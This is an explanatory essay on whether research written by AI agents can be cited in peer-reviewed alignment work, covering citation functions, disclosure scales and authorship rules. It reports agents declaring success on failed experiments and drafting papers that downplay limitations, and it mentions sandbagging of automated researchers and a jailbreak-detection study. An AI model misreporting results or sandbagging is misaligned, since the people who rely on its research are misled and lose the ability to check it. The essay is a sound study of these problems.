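# Whether Research Generated by AI Agents Can Be Cited in Peer-Reviewed Alignment Work

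## What does a citation do, and what counts as agent-generated research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and how to detect when they do not. As in other sciences, researchers check each other's papers and cite the ones that prove useful. Since 2024, AI systems have been able to produce complete research papers with little human help, and some of that work is now about alignment. Most publishers refuse to list an AI system as an author, but it is much less clear whether a researcher may cite what the system wrote. The answer depends first on what a citation is for and how much of the work the system did.

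### The jobs of a citation

A citation is a short pointer in a text that directs the reader to another work through an entry in the reference list. Writing guides tend to put evidence first. The University of British Columbia's *Citation Practices in Academic and Professional Writing* (2024), for example, lists five functions, starting with support for particular claims. Harwood (2009), in *An interview-based study of the functions of citations in academic writing*, asked twelve computer scientists and sociologists about the citations in one of their own articles and identified eleven functions. Four functions matter most for work written by an AI system.

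Most people think of a citation as support for a claim. A writer who says that some training method makes a model less deceptive, and cites a paper, is asking the reader to believe the claim because of that paper. If the paper is wrong, the reader no longer has that reason to believe it.

Researchers owe credit, in the form of a citation, to whoever had an idea first. LSE's *citations are more than merely assigning credit* (2017) notes that the sciences put special weight on being first. The idea need not be correct. Mathematicians, for example, still credit people for conjectures that turned out to be false.

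A citation also lets readers find a source and inspect it. For that, the source needs only a stable text and a stable address.

Finally, a citation can point to an object of study. A historian cites a forged letter to show that it is a forgery, and someone who measures how often AI systems invent references has to cite the papers that contain the invented ones. UBC Wiki's *Purpose of Citations* lists disputing and correcting a work among the reasons for citing it, along with using its methods or data, so a citation is not necessarily an endorsement. A paper full of mistakes may be ideal as an object of study even if it is useless as support. Whether a paper can be cited therefore depends on what the citation is for.

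### How papers enter the record

In peer review, an editor or conference committee asks independent experts to read a manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that peer review assumes the author has already checked the work and takes responsibility for it, so the reviewers only provide a second check.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it, usually on a server such as arXiv. The version of record is the fixed, permanently kept text that later authors should cite, normally the one that a journal or conference publishes. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code for a document or dataset that still leads readers there if the web address changes. Anyone who deposits a file in a public repository such as Zenodo can get a DOI, so having one doesn't show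 that an expert has read the file. Citation indexes, such as Google Scholar and Scopus, are databases of which works cite which. Universities and funders often use the citation counts from these indexes to judge researchers.

### From a question to a finished paper

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an AI agent as a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. A research agent carries out several steps of research on its own, such as planning, running experiments and writing. The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI with university researchers, does all of this for machine learning, where experiments usually run on a computer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system gets from a subject to a manuscript.

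After a user names a subfield, the system builds a list of research ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experiment plan. It searches the web and Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, and drops any idea too close to existing work. It then writes code and runs experiments in four stages: a rough first version, tuning of the settings, the main study, and ablations, which are runs with one component removed to see whether it mattered. The best result of each stage becomes the starting point of the next. After every experiment the system writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal, and it uses the notes and plots to fill in a conference template section by section. It searches for literature to cite over 20 rounds and writes a justification for each candidate reference. Finally, a separate program, the Automated Reviewer, generates five reviews and a verdict of accept or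 reject.

### Assisted or generated?

AI-assisted research is led by people who use AI for parts of the work. In agent-generated research, a research agent does most of the investigation and writing. The difference is clear at the extremes but less clear in between.

*ACORN* (Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026), a reporting checklist for studies that use AI agents, gives an unusually full account of how it was made. A coding agent drafted the checklist's items from the two psychologists' input, wrote the software and the website, compared the items with publishers' policies, drew the overview figure and came up with the acronym. But the psychologists directed the work, wrote the manuscript, read all the outputs and took full responsibility for the content. This is AI-assisted research, although the agent did a great deal of it.

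Most disclosures are harder to place. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) sorts the AI-use statements of 159 papers by the most substantial work the AI did. In 24 of them, about 15%, an agent did research work largely on its own, such as running experiments or synthesising literature. In another 37, the AI contributed ideas or analysis that the authors then acted on. No statement denies using AI. Some wording is too vague to classify with confidence. For example, help with "writing this paper" could mean polishing sentences or producing the research.

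A longer statement about AI use is not necessarily clearer. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that AI helped with hypotheses, methods, code, interpretation, drafting and many other tasks, but not with the title, the keywords, the paper's structure or the experimental parameters. The authors also say they reviewed everything. Readers cannot tell from such a list whether AI did 10% of the work or 90%.

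*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), a survey of computer scientists, distinguishes research by the level of human involvement. Involvement is high when the author supplies most of the contribution and initiative and supervises the AI's output closely. It is low when the AI supplies most of both and the author supervises loosely. But contribution and supervision can vary independently, so neither definition fits a paper for which an agent did nearly everything and a person then spent a month checking every line.

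Selection causes a similar difficulty. When Yamada and colleagues tested the AI Scientist on a real workshop, they changed nothing in the papers but picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They argue that without this filtering the same papers would still have existed, only among others and at a greater total cost. They are right about the text and figures, but deciding which results are worth showing is also part of research, and a reader of the three selected papers cannot see the outputs they were chosen from.

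### The four-tier scale

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system as first author, made the most developed attempt to measure the mix of human and AI work. The organisers wanted the agent to be the primary contributor, much like the sole first author of an ordinary paper, and work done mainly by people was not eligible. People could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, while the agent did the coding, figures and writing.

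Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, set out the scale on which every submission had to place itself:

| Category | Share of the contribution |
|---|---|
| A | at least 95% human |
| B | 50 to 95% human |
| C | 50 to 95% AI |
| D | at least 95% AI |

Authors gave a separate letter for each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the data, and writing.

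*LECTOR* (2025), a paper on scheduling revision for people learning vocabulary or other material, includes a completed form. The hypothesis stage has a C, because people supplied the initial direction and some existing papers and the AI did the rest. The experiment, analysis and writing each have a D. The AI designed, coded and ran the experiment, while people only checked for departures from the research objectives. People also reviewed and verified the results of the analysis, and during the writing they stepped in for formatting problems and tasks the AI had repeatedly failed at.

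The conference's public list, Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, adds the letters for the four stages into a single score out of 12. That maximum would be consistent with counting an A as 0 and a D as 3, which would give *LECTOR* 11. The single score doesn't show how much the agent did at each stage. Suppose a researcher works out the hypothesis alone (A), then designs the experiment and writes most of the code (B), while an agent does most of the analysis (C) and writes the entire manuscript (D). The total is 6. A paper with B for hypothesis and writing and C for experiment and analysis also gets 6, although a person did most of its writing and an agent did most of its experiment. For someone who wants to cite an experimental result, the letters for experiment and analysis matter far more than the letter for writing.

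A plainer weakness of the scale is that authors grade themselves. In *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025), a study of how people on Reddit discussed changes of GPT model, the form gives B, B, A and B, which means mostly human work throughout. But the explanations beside the letters describe AI agents developing the topic and the hypotheses, designing the whole experimental pipeline, carrying out all the data analysis and generating all the written content. Whoever filled in the form quite possibly read the scale backwards, in which case the letters should be C, C, D and C, and the total rises from 3 to 9. The mismatch is visible only because the form includes such frank explanations. Authors may also have motives for understating AI's role, since, as Bianchi and colleagues remark, researchers often hide how they use AI.

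### Why alignment is a special case

Alignment researchers have never been able to simply cite peer-reviewed work and be wary of the rest, a rule of thumb that would settle most of these difficulties in many disciplines. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed papers and acknowledges that this excludes a significant portion of the field. Safety research often appears first on preprint servers, and some communities hold their main discussions on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

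Unreviewed work is also influential in the field. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 benchmarks, or standard tests of how safe a model is, and finds that 36% of them circulate only as preprints. One of these, AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, has more than 2,600 citations. An alignment researcher who rejected agent-generated work only because no journal had reviewed it would therefore be applying a standard that the field does not apply to people. However, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports evidence consistent with the view that the field largely lacks organised independent verification, so readers cannot assume that anyone outside the original team has tested an unreviewed alignment result.

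Laboratories publish much of the rest themselves, and in this work alignment researchers have begun to delegate whole stretches of their research to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, appeared on the research blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They used agents because, they write, the field has more promising directions than people to pursue them. Nine agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour.

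Agents in a later Anthropic study wrote documents that were closer to papers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception and flattering the user, and the benchmarks to measure each. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each of the five picked a method and wrote it up as a "mini-paper" with an abstract, a motivation and at least five references. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained a model for about half an hour and sent it for scoring. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues put the cost at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At those prices, agents will probably write many alignment documents, most of which will probably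 never be submitted to a journal.

### To be an author, to be published, to be cited

Different people decide on authorship, publication and citation, and they do so at different times. A publisher sets the rule on whether an AI system may be listed as an author. An editor or programme committee decides whether a given piece of work may appear in a journal or at a conference. Whoever writes a later paper decides whether to cite that work, and the later paper's reviewers and editor let the reference stand or ask for its removal.

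Gusev and Bernal Neira treat authorship and citation separately in their own paper. The two Purdue University researchers gave swarms of agents (large groups that work together) a subject and told them to make progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the pair could review. The researchers note that authorship rules exclude AI tools, and they list only themselves as authors. But their sixth reference is the agents' unedited output, as it stood on 25 September 2026. Citing a text does not make anyone its author, so the authorship rules had no bearing on the reference.

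Their paper is a preprint, and a journal's editor might still object to that entry, but the objection would need a basis other than authorship. For instance, if the pair had cited one of the agents' unchecked proofs as support for a theorem, an editor would want to know who had checked the proof, just as they would if a person had written it.

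## How does research by an agent differ from research about one?

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite their agents' unedited output as data about agents, so the proofs in it need not be correct. A mathematician who built on one of those proofs would be using the same output as research by an agent, and would need that proof to be correct.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes attempts to automate machine learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. The coding agent would call its work "the first ever paper" in a field, whatever the results were. That phrase is evidence that agents oversell when it is quoted in a paper about the agent, but in a paper by the agent it would be a false claim, and anyone who cited the paper for it would spread the mistake. For the phrase to serve as evidence, the quotation only has to be genuine and Trehan and Chopra's description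 of the circumstances accurate.

### Instruments and informants

Philosophers of testimony draw a similar distinction, between informants and what Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker call mere sources of information. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) gives a thermometer as an example of a mere source, since people check whether it is calibrated but not whether it is honest. An informant is a speaker whom others can believe, challenge or hold to a retraction. Petruzella argues that people already treat chatbots as informants on most subjects, because they argue with chatbots and accept their corrections.

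Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think this is a mistake. They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not made a claim, because it cannot defend what it says or take the blame for being wrong. Sparrow and Flenady hold that AI output is like the squawk, and gives no reason for belief until a person vouches for it. That person need not understand how the machine works, and a long record of watching it get things right may be enough.

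Others would extend the concept of testimony instead. Freiman (2024) proposes a category of "AI-testimony" for output that states something, reaches the reader with no other human directly involved, and seems to the reader like a person's words. Few published agent-written papers would meet the second condition, since people usually choose and edit them. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) classifies beliefs formed from AI output by whether the recipient takes that output at face value. This approach suits citation best, because one paper can study an agent-written sentence while another relies on it as a premise.

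The dispute matters less for arguments than for experimental reports. A reader can check a proof line by line and accept it without trusting whoever wrote it. But a reader who is told that a detector missed 85% of attacks must either trust the report or repeat the experiment.

### Four cases

An agent may write about something other than AI. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents wrote follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions the original scientists had proposed. Citing one of these follow-ups for its result would mean using it as evidence about the natural world. It would be poor evidence, since the study found the agents' papers unreliable and incomplete.

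When people write about an agent, they cite its work as evidence of how it behaves. *Into the Unknown* is such a paper, and the failures that make the follow-ups poor science are its main findings. However, a paper about agents can still depend on an agent being right. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) collects 800 records of agents attempting research and sorts the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge assigned the labels, and the researchers compared its labels with those of human experts on 50 of the records. The paper's counts depend on the judge's labels being accurate, though not on the agents' research being correct.

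An agent may also write about AI systems, as it usually does in alignment research. Papers that cite this work use it as evidence about the systems the agent studied, so the findings have to be right, just as they would in chemistry. The same text may interest people who study the agent that wrote it.

Finally, people may report a method or dataset that an agent invented. *AgentRxiv* (2025) mentions a team of AI agents that worked with human researchers on nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. A later author who cites that work for the nanobodies relies on the tests and the people who reported them, because how the agents arrived at the design doesn't affect whether a nanobody binds. The citation also gives credit for the invention, but the human authors are responsible for the report.

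A method is easiest to judge independently of its inventor when there is an agreed way to score it. Trehan and Chopra note that Google's AlphaEvolve requires a scoring method that a human expert has defined in advance. Datasets are harder to judge this way. If an agent labelled 10,000 model answers as honest or deceptive and people checked 200 of them, the other 9,800 labels would still be the agent's unchecked judgments.

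One project can contain several of these cases. Anthropic's automated researchers wrote mini-papers about AI models, while Chen and colleagues wrote about those automated researchers and the methods they found.

### A paper and the account of how it was made

Trehan and Chopra's project produced both kinds of paper. *The Consistency Confound* (2025), on detecting jailbreaks, is mostly the work of AI systems, and Agents4Science accepted it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* is the two researchers' account of the project.

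The aim was to see how far language models could get with basic tools and little purpose-built software. Six agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each handled one stage: generating ideas, turning them into hypotheses, planning experiments, evaluating the output, revising the plan and outlining the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments, then turned the outline into a full text. Each idea had its own folder of notes, code and results, and the agents chose which files to read.

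The ideas came from a pool of more than 135 papers on AI safety, world models (which predict how an environment will respond to actions) and systems of several learning agents. The idea agent combined two papers at a time. Trehan and Chopra shortlisted the resulting ideas with help from AI reviewers, asked source-paper authors for their opinion, and pursued four of them.

| Idea | Outcome | What happened |
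|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agents that adapt to a stranger's signals | Failed during execution | The coding agent kept returning to an unmaintained software package and wrote a simplified prototype |
| Planning ahead in a world model that includes chance | Failed at evaluation | Training was too slow, so the coding agent dropped the planning method at the heart of the idea |
| A world model trained on an image model's perceptions instead of raw pixels | Failed at evaluation | The code passed zeros in place of real rewards, and the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks |
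| Detecting jailbreaks from inconsistent answers | Accepted at Agents4Science | The detector failed, and the paper became a study of why |

Trehan and Chopra attribute the problems to six recurring causes. The agents fell back on habits from their training data, simplified the plan when it became difficult, and lost track of earlier decisions in long jobs. They also declared success when an experiment had plainly failed, lacked the practical knowledge that experienced researchers take for granted, and showed poor judgement about what makes a good experiment. These observations come from four ideas, and Trehan and Chopra did not measure how often each problem occurs. One in four is also not a success rate, because they chose the jailbreak idea after learning from earlier attempts and favoured feasibility, giving up some novelty. The idea needed data analysis but no complicated model to train.

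The models also date from 2025. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave newer agents large budgets and almost unlimited computing power. They handled the engineering without human help, but their papers fell short of what researchers submit to top conferences. Experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting, but when results refuted those hypotheses, the agents struggled to find a new approach, which was the step that went well in Trehan and Chopra's project.

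### What the surviving paper found

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The agents' first idea was that a jailbreak makes a model's safety training conflict with its training to follow instructions, so its answers should vary more than usual. They measured this variation with semantic entropy, a technique for detecting when a model is making things up. The detector samples several answers to the same prompt and groups them by meaning. In the simplest version, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all groups, where *p* is the fraction of answers in each group. If all five answers are refusals, they form one group and the entropy is 0. With two refusals, two compliant answers and one hedged answer, it is about 1.05 (using natural logarithms). A high value is supposed to indicate an attack.

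On two model families, Llama and Qwen, and two sets of test prompts, the detector missed between 85% and 98% of the cases it should have flagged. Simpler measures did better, and the results were sensitive to small changes in the settings. The paper attributes 73% to 97% of the misses to the "consistency confound" of its title. Well-aligned models refuse harmful requests in nearly the same words each time, so their entropy is low and the detector treats the prompt as safe.

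Three AI reviewers and one human reviewed the paper. The human and two of the AI reviewers gave it a borderline accept, and the third AI reviewer gave it a strong accept and identified no significant weaknesses. The paper also passed a code audit.

Trehan and Chopra's account is a better source than the conference's disclosure form on how much people helped. The form rates the writing D, meaning AI did at least 95% of it, and describes the human role as a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. But Trehan and Chopra describe two rounds of editing with Claude Code, the second to tone down optimistic claims. The early automated drafts played down serious limitations, and people had to identify degenerate outputs and make sure the paper reported the statistical problems openly. People therefore contributed a good deal to the limitations section, which a careful reader probably relies on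 most.

A later alignment paper could cite *The Consistency Confound* as evidence that the version of semantic entropy it tested performed badly on the models and prompts it used, and credit it for naming the effect. It could not fairly cite the paper for the broader claim that inconsistent answers never reveal a jailbreak, since the abstract limits the conclusion to "this SE variant". A study of AI-written research could cite the same paper as an example of that research even if its percentages were wrong.

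*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* can support claims about how the agents worked, where they failed and what people did for them. It adds almost nothing to the case for the jailbreak finding, because Trehan and Chopra reprint the abstract but report no second test of the result. Some of their claims are also conjecture, such as the suggestion that agents declare success too readily because training rewards them for being agreeable. Their reference list names Trehan as the only author of *The Consistency Confound*, so a citation copied from it would not show that AI systems did most of the work.

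### When a model studies models

An agent that writes about language models is itself running on one, which gives alignment researchers a reason for caution that biologists don't have when an agent writes about nanobodies.

An agent studying other models may fail to look for a flaw it shares with them, because developers train language models on much the same text and by similar methods. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* offers some evidence that agents fail alike. It compared eight combinations of a model and the software around it, and found the same core failure patterns in all eight. But the rate at which they fabricated things varied substantially, so switching models can make a real difference. The study is also only indirect evidence about whether a model overlooks misbehaviour in other models, because it concerns mistakes in doing research.

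An agent that studies models like itself may also have something like a competing interest. Scientists disclose when they own shares in the company whose drug they are testing. A model owns nothing, but its training could still bias its judgement of similar models, and a misaligned model might bias the results on purpose. Trehan and Chopra point to work at Anthropic on agents that could sandbag other automated researchers, quietly holding them back through the feedback they give. I know of no evidence of anything like this in their own project.

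An ordinary competing interest is easier to establish, because a company that uses its own agent to study its own models has a stake in the results.

Being a language model doesn't give an agent inside knowledge of language models. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces models' stock denial of being conscious to the small set of example dialogues that developers used later in training. The denial was common there but almost absent from the huge body of text the models first learned from. Šekrst argues that such a statement is evidence only if, roughly, it refers to the state in question and was caused by that state. So an agent that explains why models refuse by describing itself has only provided data about itself, whereas one that measures refusals in other models has offered a finding that people can test.

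The main reply to both worries is that the research can be tested. Other people can rerun an experiment, use different models as subjects, and have a different company's model (or a person) redo the analysis. If the results are the same, what the original agent was inclined to overlook no longer matters much. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The reply works well for many of the claims in *The Consistency Confound*, because anyone with the code and the prompts can check whether the detector missed 85% or 40%.

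But a rerun cannot show whether those cases should count as misses. According to the paper, most of them were prompts that the model refused. These are misses if the detector is meant to spot people attempting an attack, but not if it is meant to stop harmful answers from getting out, because a refusal leaves no harmful answer to stop.

Unlike the agents, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) excluded refused attacks in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, reasoning that existing defences had already worked, and looked for the attacks that a model answers. Their score measures how uncertain a model is about the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of a single answer. On Llama 3 8B it averaged 0.44 for jailbreak prompts, 0.12 for openly harmful requests and 0.15 for harmless ones. They too found that stock refusals produce low entropy. Yet their detector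 caught all the successful attacks on that model, although 28% of its alarms were false, and it worked poorly on Vicuna, a model with weak safety training. The agents warned that stronger alignment can break detection, whereas Rubenbauer and colleagues found that detection needs a well-aligned model. Because the two measures differ, this finding does not refute the agents' result, but it does show how much the conclusion depends on what counts as a jailbreak.

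This should not be blamed on a blind spot peculiar to AI. One of the four reviewers was human, and the weaknesses that Trehan and Chopra list from the reviews do not include the treatment of refusals.

Alignment research involves many of what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks without clear criteria for success on which human judgement is unreliable. One example is deciding what a good score on a deception benchmark implies about a model's general honesty. They argue that agents with no intention of sabotage could still produce convincing research with systematic errors, and that people would find these errors harder to spot than those in human work, but they do not provide a measured error rate.

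Using several models helps less here than it seems to. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of misreading a result. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five misread it is 1 in 100,000. If the mistakes all come from something the models share, the chance is still 1 in 10. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies combining correlated evidence as a problem that current methods of supervising agents do not solve well. That leaves people to think the interpretation through, which *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes as a comparatively weak check. An author who relies on an agent's interpretation, and not just its measurements, would therefore do better to explain and defend the reasoning than just cite it.

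## Can an AI system be an author?

Readers who doubt the reasoning in a paper can usually ask its authors about it. That is harder when a research agent did the reasoning, because nearly all publishers refuse to list an AI system as an author.

Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several papers named it as a co-author. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) describes how guidelines quickly ended the practice, although a few scholars still argue for it.

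### What the rules require

The best-known definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which has over 4,500 member journals according to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*. Everyone on the byline must have:

- contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data
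- drafted the paper or revised it critically
- approved the final version
- agreed to be accountable for all of the work, and to make sure that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation.

A research agent can design a study, analyse the results and draft the paper. The obstacles to listing it as an author are approval and accountability. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, holds that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that most publishers follow this position. Who owns the copyright in a text is a separate question from who is accountable for it.

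*Quick clarification on authorship* reproduces the three authorship criteria of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science publisher. An author must be an identifiable human being, must have made a substantial intellectual contribution and helped to draft or revise the paper, and must take full responsibility for everything in it. Elsevier and the *Science* journals also ban AI authors.

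The philosophy journal *Ethics* has a stricter policy. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the journal refuses work that an AI has authored or co-authored, and considers it plagiarism to present an AI's sentences as one's own. So a philosopher who uses AI text has to disclose it without naming the AI as an author.

These rules can exclude people too. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a one-line prompt, reads the resulting paper and submits it. The agent cannot be an author because it is not a person, and the researcher arguably cannot be one because they contributed almost nothing. A journal that applied the ACM's criteria strictly would have nobody to list, so it could not publish the paper however good it was.

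### The argument from accountability

The reasoning behind the ban goes roughly like this:

1. Every author of a paper must be accountable for it.
2. Only a moral agent, meaning someone who can act on moral choices, can be accountable.
3. No current AI system is a moral agent.
4. Therefore, no current AI system can be an author.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend every step of the argument. They insist on accountability because someone has to answer for irreproducible data or images that look fabricated, and because bad research can do harm, for example when a regulator relies on it to approve a medical product.

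They tie accountability to moral agency with the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but nobody would hold the child morally responsible, though the parent may be, because the parent had a duty to supervise. They think a research agent is like the child because it causes things to happen without understanding its duties or being moved by them. They find too little evidence that current systems have what such understanding requires, such as consciousness, a personal history or the capacity for guilt. They accept that future systems might qualify, but they don't think this justifies treating current systems as accountable, just as an eight-year-old's future adulthood doesn't justify letting the child vote now.

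The claim about moral agency is the easiest to dispute. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers use a less demanding standard and already grant AI systems some degree of moral agency. But an editor can reject AI authorship without deciding what a machine understands, because nobody can hold the machine accountable for what it writes. This argument is closer to COPE's reasoning, but it depends on the law, and a legislature could one day make AI systems legal persons, as corporations are. Resnik and colleagues reply that legal status would not settle the ethical question. They also doubt that the law will change quickly, since US corporations have had legal rights for over 130 years and patent law still does not recognise them as inventors.

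### Answering questions and bearing consequences

Accountability means both answering questions about a paper and bearing the consequences if it is wrong, and it is possible to do one without the other. Caparelli Piochi writes in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a 2026 poster at the machine learning conference ICML, that an AI system cannot sign a copyright transfer, testify in a research integrity investigation, face professional sanctions for fabrication, or respond to criticism after publication.

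The claim about criticism seems too strong. An agent can explain a step in a proof, rerun an analysis or draft a correction, and it may well reply sooner than a busy human author. But it is hard to know whether its answer describes what happened. If a critic asks six months later why the paper left out 12 of the 200 test prompts, a person may remember the reason. A model has only the execution log (the stored record of its prompts, code and outputs), if someone kept it. Without the log, the model can offer only a plausible guess. The developer may also have withdrawn that version of the model by then. AI systems therefore often fail at answering criticism, but better record-keeping could fix much of the problem.

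Record-keeping would not make an AI agent face consequences for its errors. A scientist who fabricates data may lose a job, a grant and the trust of colleagues, and that risk gives people a reason to check their work before they submit it. Resnik and colleagues compare an unreliable agent to a faulty fuel pump, which a mechanic repairs or replaces but does not blame. A journal could refuse all papers from a certain model, and the model's developer might retrain it to make fewer mistakes. That would be useful, but the developer would bear the loss, and retraining the model would be a repair, like fixing the pump.

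The ACM allows an author who met its criteria but died before publication to stay on the byline as a co-author, with the estate's permission, even though a dead author cannot answer questions or suffer consequences. This exception does little harm because the author accepted responsibility while alive and the surviving co-authors can still answer for the paper.

But if living co-authors can take responsibility for a dead co-author's work, perhaps they could do the same for an AI's. In a reply to *Quick clarification on authorship*, a reader proposes making the AI a co-author with no responsibility of its own, since the ACM already makes every human author responsible for the whole paper. Another reader there objects that whoever takes credit for a paper's merits should also take the blame for its faults. The proposal would be safe enough as long as a person did answer for the AI's part, but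 readers could no longer assume that everyone named in the byline stands behind the paper.

### What scientists owe for their agents' work

If the agent cannot be responsible, the people who use it have to be. Resnik and colleagues give them three duties.

Scientists who use an AI agent must oversee it throughout the project, as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They must disclose what it did, including whether it designed or ran the experiments, and name the system and its version. The disclosure should be easy to find and plainly written. The scientists must remain accountable after publication by answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting errors and responding to allegations of misconduct. If the agent invented data or copied text, they should be held morally responsible and may also be legally liable.

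Resnik and colleagues admit that this is harsher than the treatment of laboratory heads, who do not usually take full responsibility for a student's misconduct. But a university can discipline the student, whereas no one is accountable for an agent's misconduct unless a person takes responsibility for it. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* calls this lack of accountability a "responsibility gap" and suggests that institutions may need new roles, such as AI-validation specialists. US federal rules already allow a finding of misconduct against someone who was reckless but did not intend to deceive. Resnik and colleagues think that using AI for research without reviewing its output would count as reckless, although they concede that a case over an agent's misconduct would be unprecedented.

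One proposal for papers with no eligible author is that people should contribute more from the start. If it is too late for that, someone could audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation. This would be useful to readers and much better than inventing a human contribution. This approach doesn't help with a finished paper that is correct and needs nothing more.

Pennock, one of the three, writes in an earlier essay, *AI and Responsible Authorship*, that scientific authorship is less about writing the text than about authorising the paper as a fair representation of the evidence. On that view, someone who spent a month checking every line of an agent's work could honestly sign the resulting paper. The ICMJE and the ACM would still ask what that person had contributed to the research.

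### Hidden machines and nominal signatures

Caparelli Piochi supports the ban on AI authors but thinks that a ban alone does damage. If the AI can receive no credit, researchers have a reason to hide its role and claim the credit themselves. The poster compares rates of AI use and disclosure. Liang et al. estimated that 9 to 16% of 950,000 papers from 2023 and 2024 involved AI, while under 3% disclosed it. In Dergaa et al.'s survey of 416 researchers, the rates were 37% for use in manuscripts and 14% for disclosure.

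These gaps show that people often keep quiet about using AI, but they don't show that the authorship ban is the reason. Both studies date from before research agents were in wide use, and someone who used ChatGPT to fix their grammar would not have listed it as an author under any rule. Some may also fear that readers will think less of them. Lifting the ban would not guarantee honesty either, because authors may slant their accounts towards whatever the venue rewards. Agents4Science required an AI first author, and Trehan and Chopra's form there understated the human work on their jailbreak paper.

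Caparelli Piochi recommends that when an AI produces a paper's core findings, the paper include a separate, mandatory section on what the system did, and that named people each take responsibility for specific aspects of the work. This would make it harder to hide the AI's role, though it would still depend on people telling the truth.

A signature on a paper is evidence of accountability only if the signer has checked the work. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that designed three psychology studies, collected data online from 288 people, analysed the results and wrote the manuscripts. A full study took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, not counting roughly $4,500 in payments to participants. Wehr and colleagues say such work raises important questions about who deserves scientific credit. It also makes accountability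 easy to fake, because someone could read a manuscript like this in an hour and sign it without opening the data.

That signature would look the same as one from a person who had rerun the analysis. Editors could tell them apart by asking the signer why the agent excluded certain participants, which analyses it tried and abandoned, and what result would have changed the conclusion. A person who has to ask the agent for every answer is not really taking responsibility for the paper. Wehr and six colleagues put their own names on their account of the system and released the data and code, so outsiders can check much of the work. But the workflows belong to Explore Science, the company that employs some of the seven, so outsiders can't inspect everything.

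Someone who reads a text carefully may still miss things they would have caught by writing it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who doubts that even experts know everything that shapes their choice of words. Someone might approve an AI's sentence without realising that they would have phrased it slightly differently and given readers a different message. In an alignment paper, "the model deceived the user" and "the model gave the user a false answer" are different findings, but a tired reader might approve either. Schwitzgebel does not call for rejecting all use of AI in writing.

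When nobody can follow the AI's reasoning, Caparelli Piochi would hold the authors responsible for how they validated the result, for disclosing the limits of that validation, and for deciding to publish. That seems fair, and it fits Sparrow and Flenady's view that whoever vouches for a machine does not need to understand how it works.

### Who signs in practice

When an OpenAI model solved the Erdős unit distance problem, about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart, the technical paper's byline was just "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI explained that the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. *Authorship in the AI Age* accepts this for this paper and compares it with a Higgs boson paper by the "ATLAS Collaboration", though that paper names nearly 3,000 people at the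 end. The post argues that OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model, and name a corresponding author, if it wants to publish in a journal.

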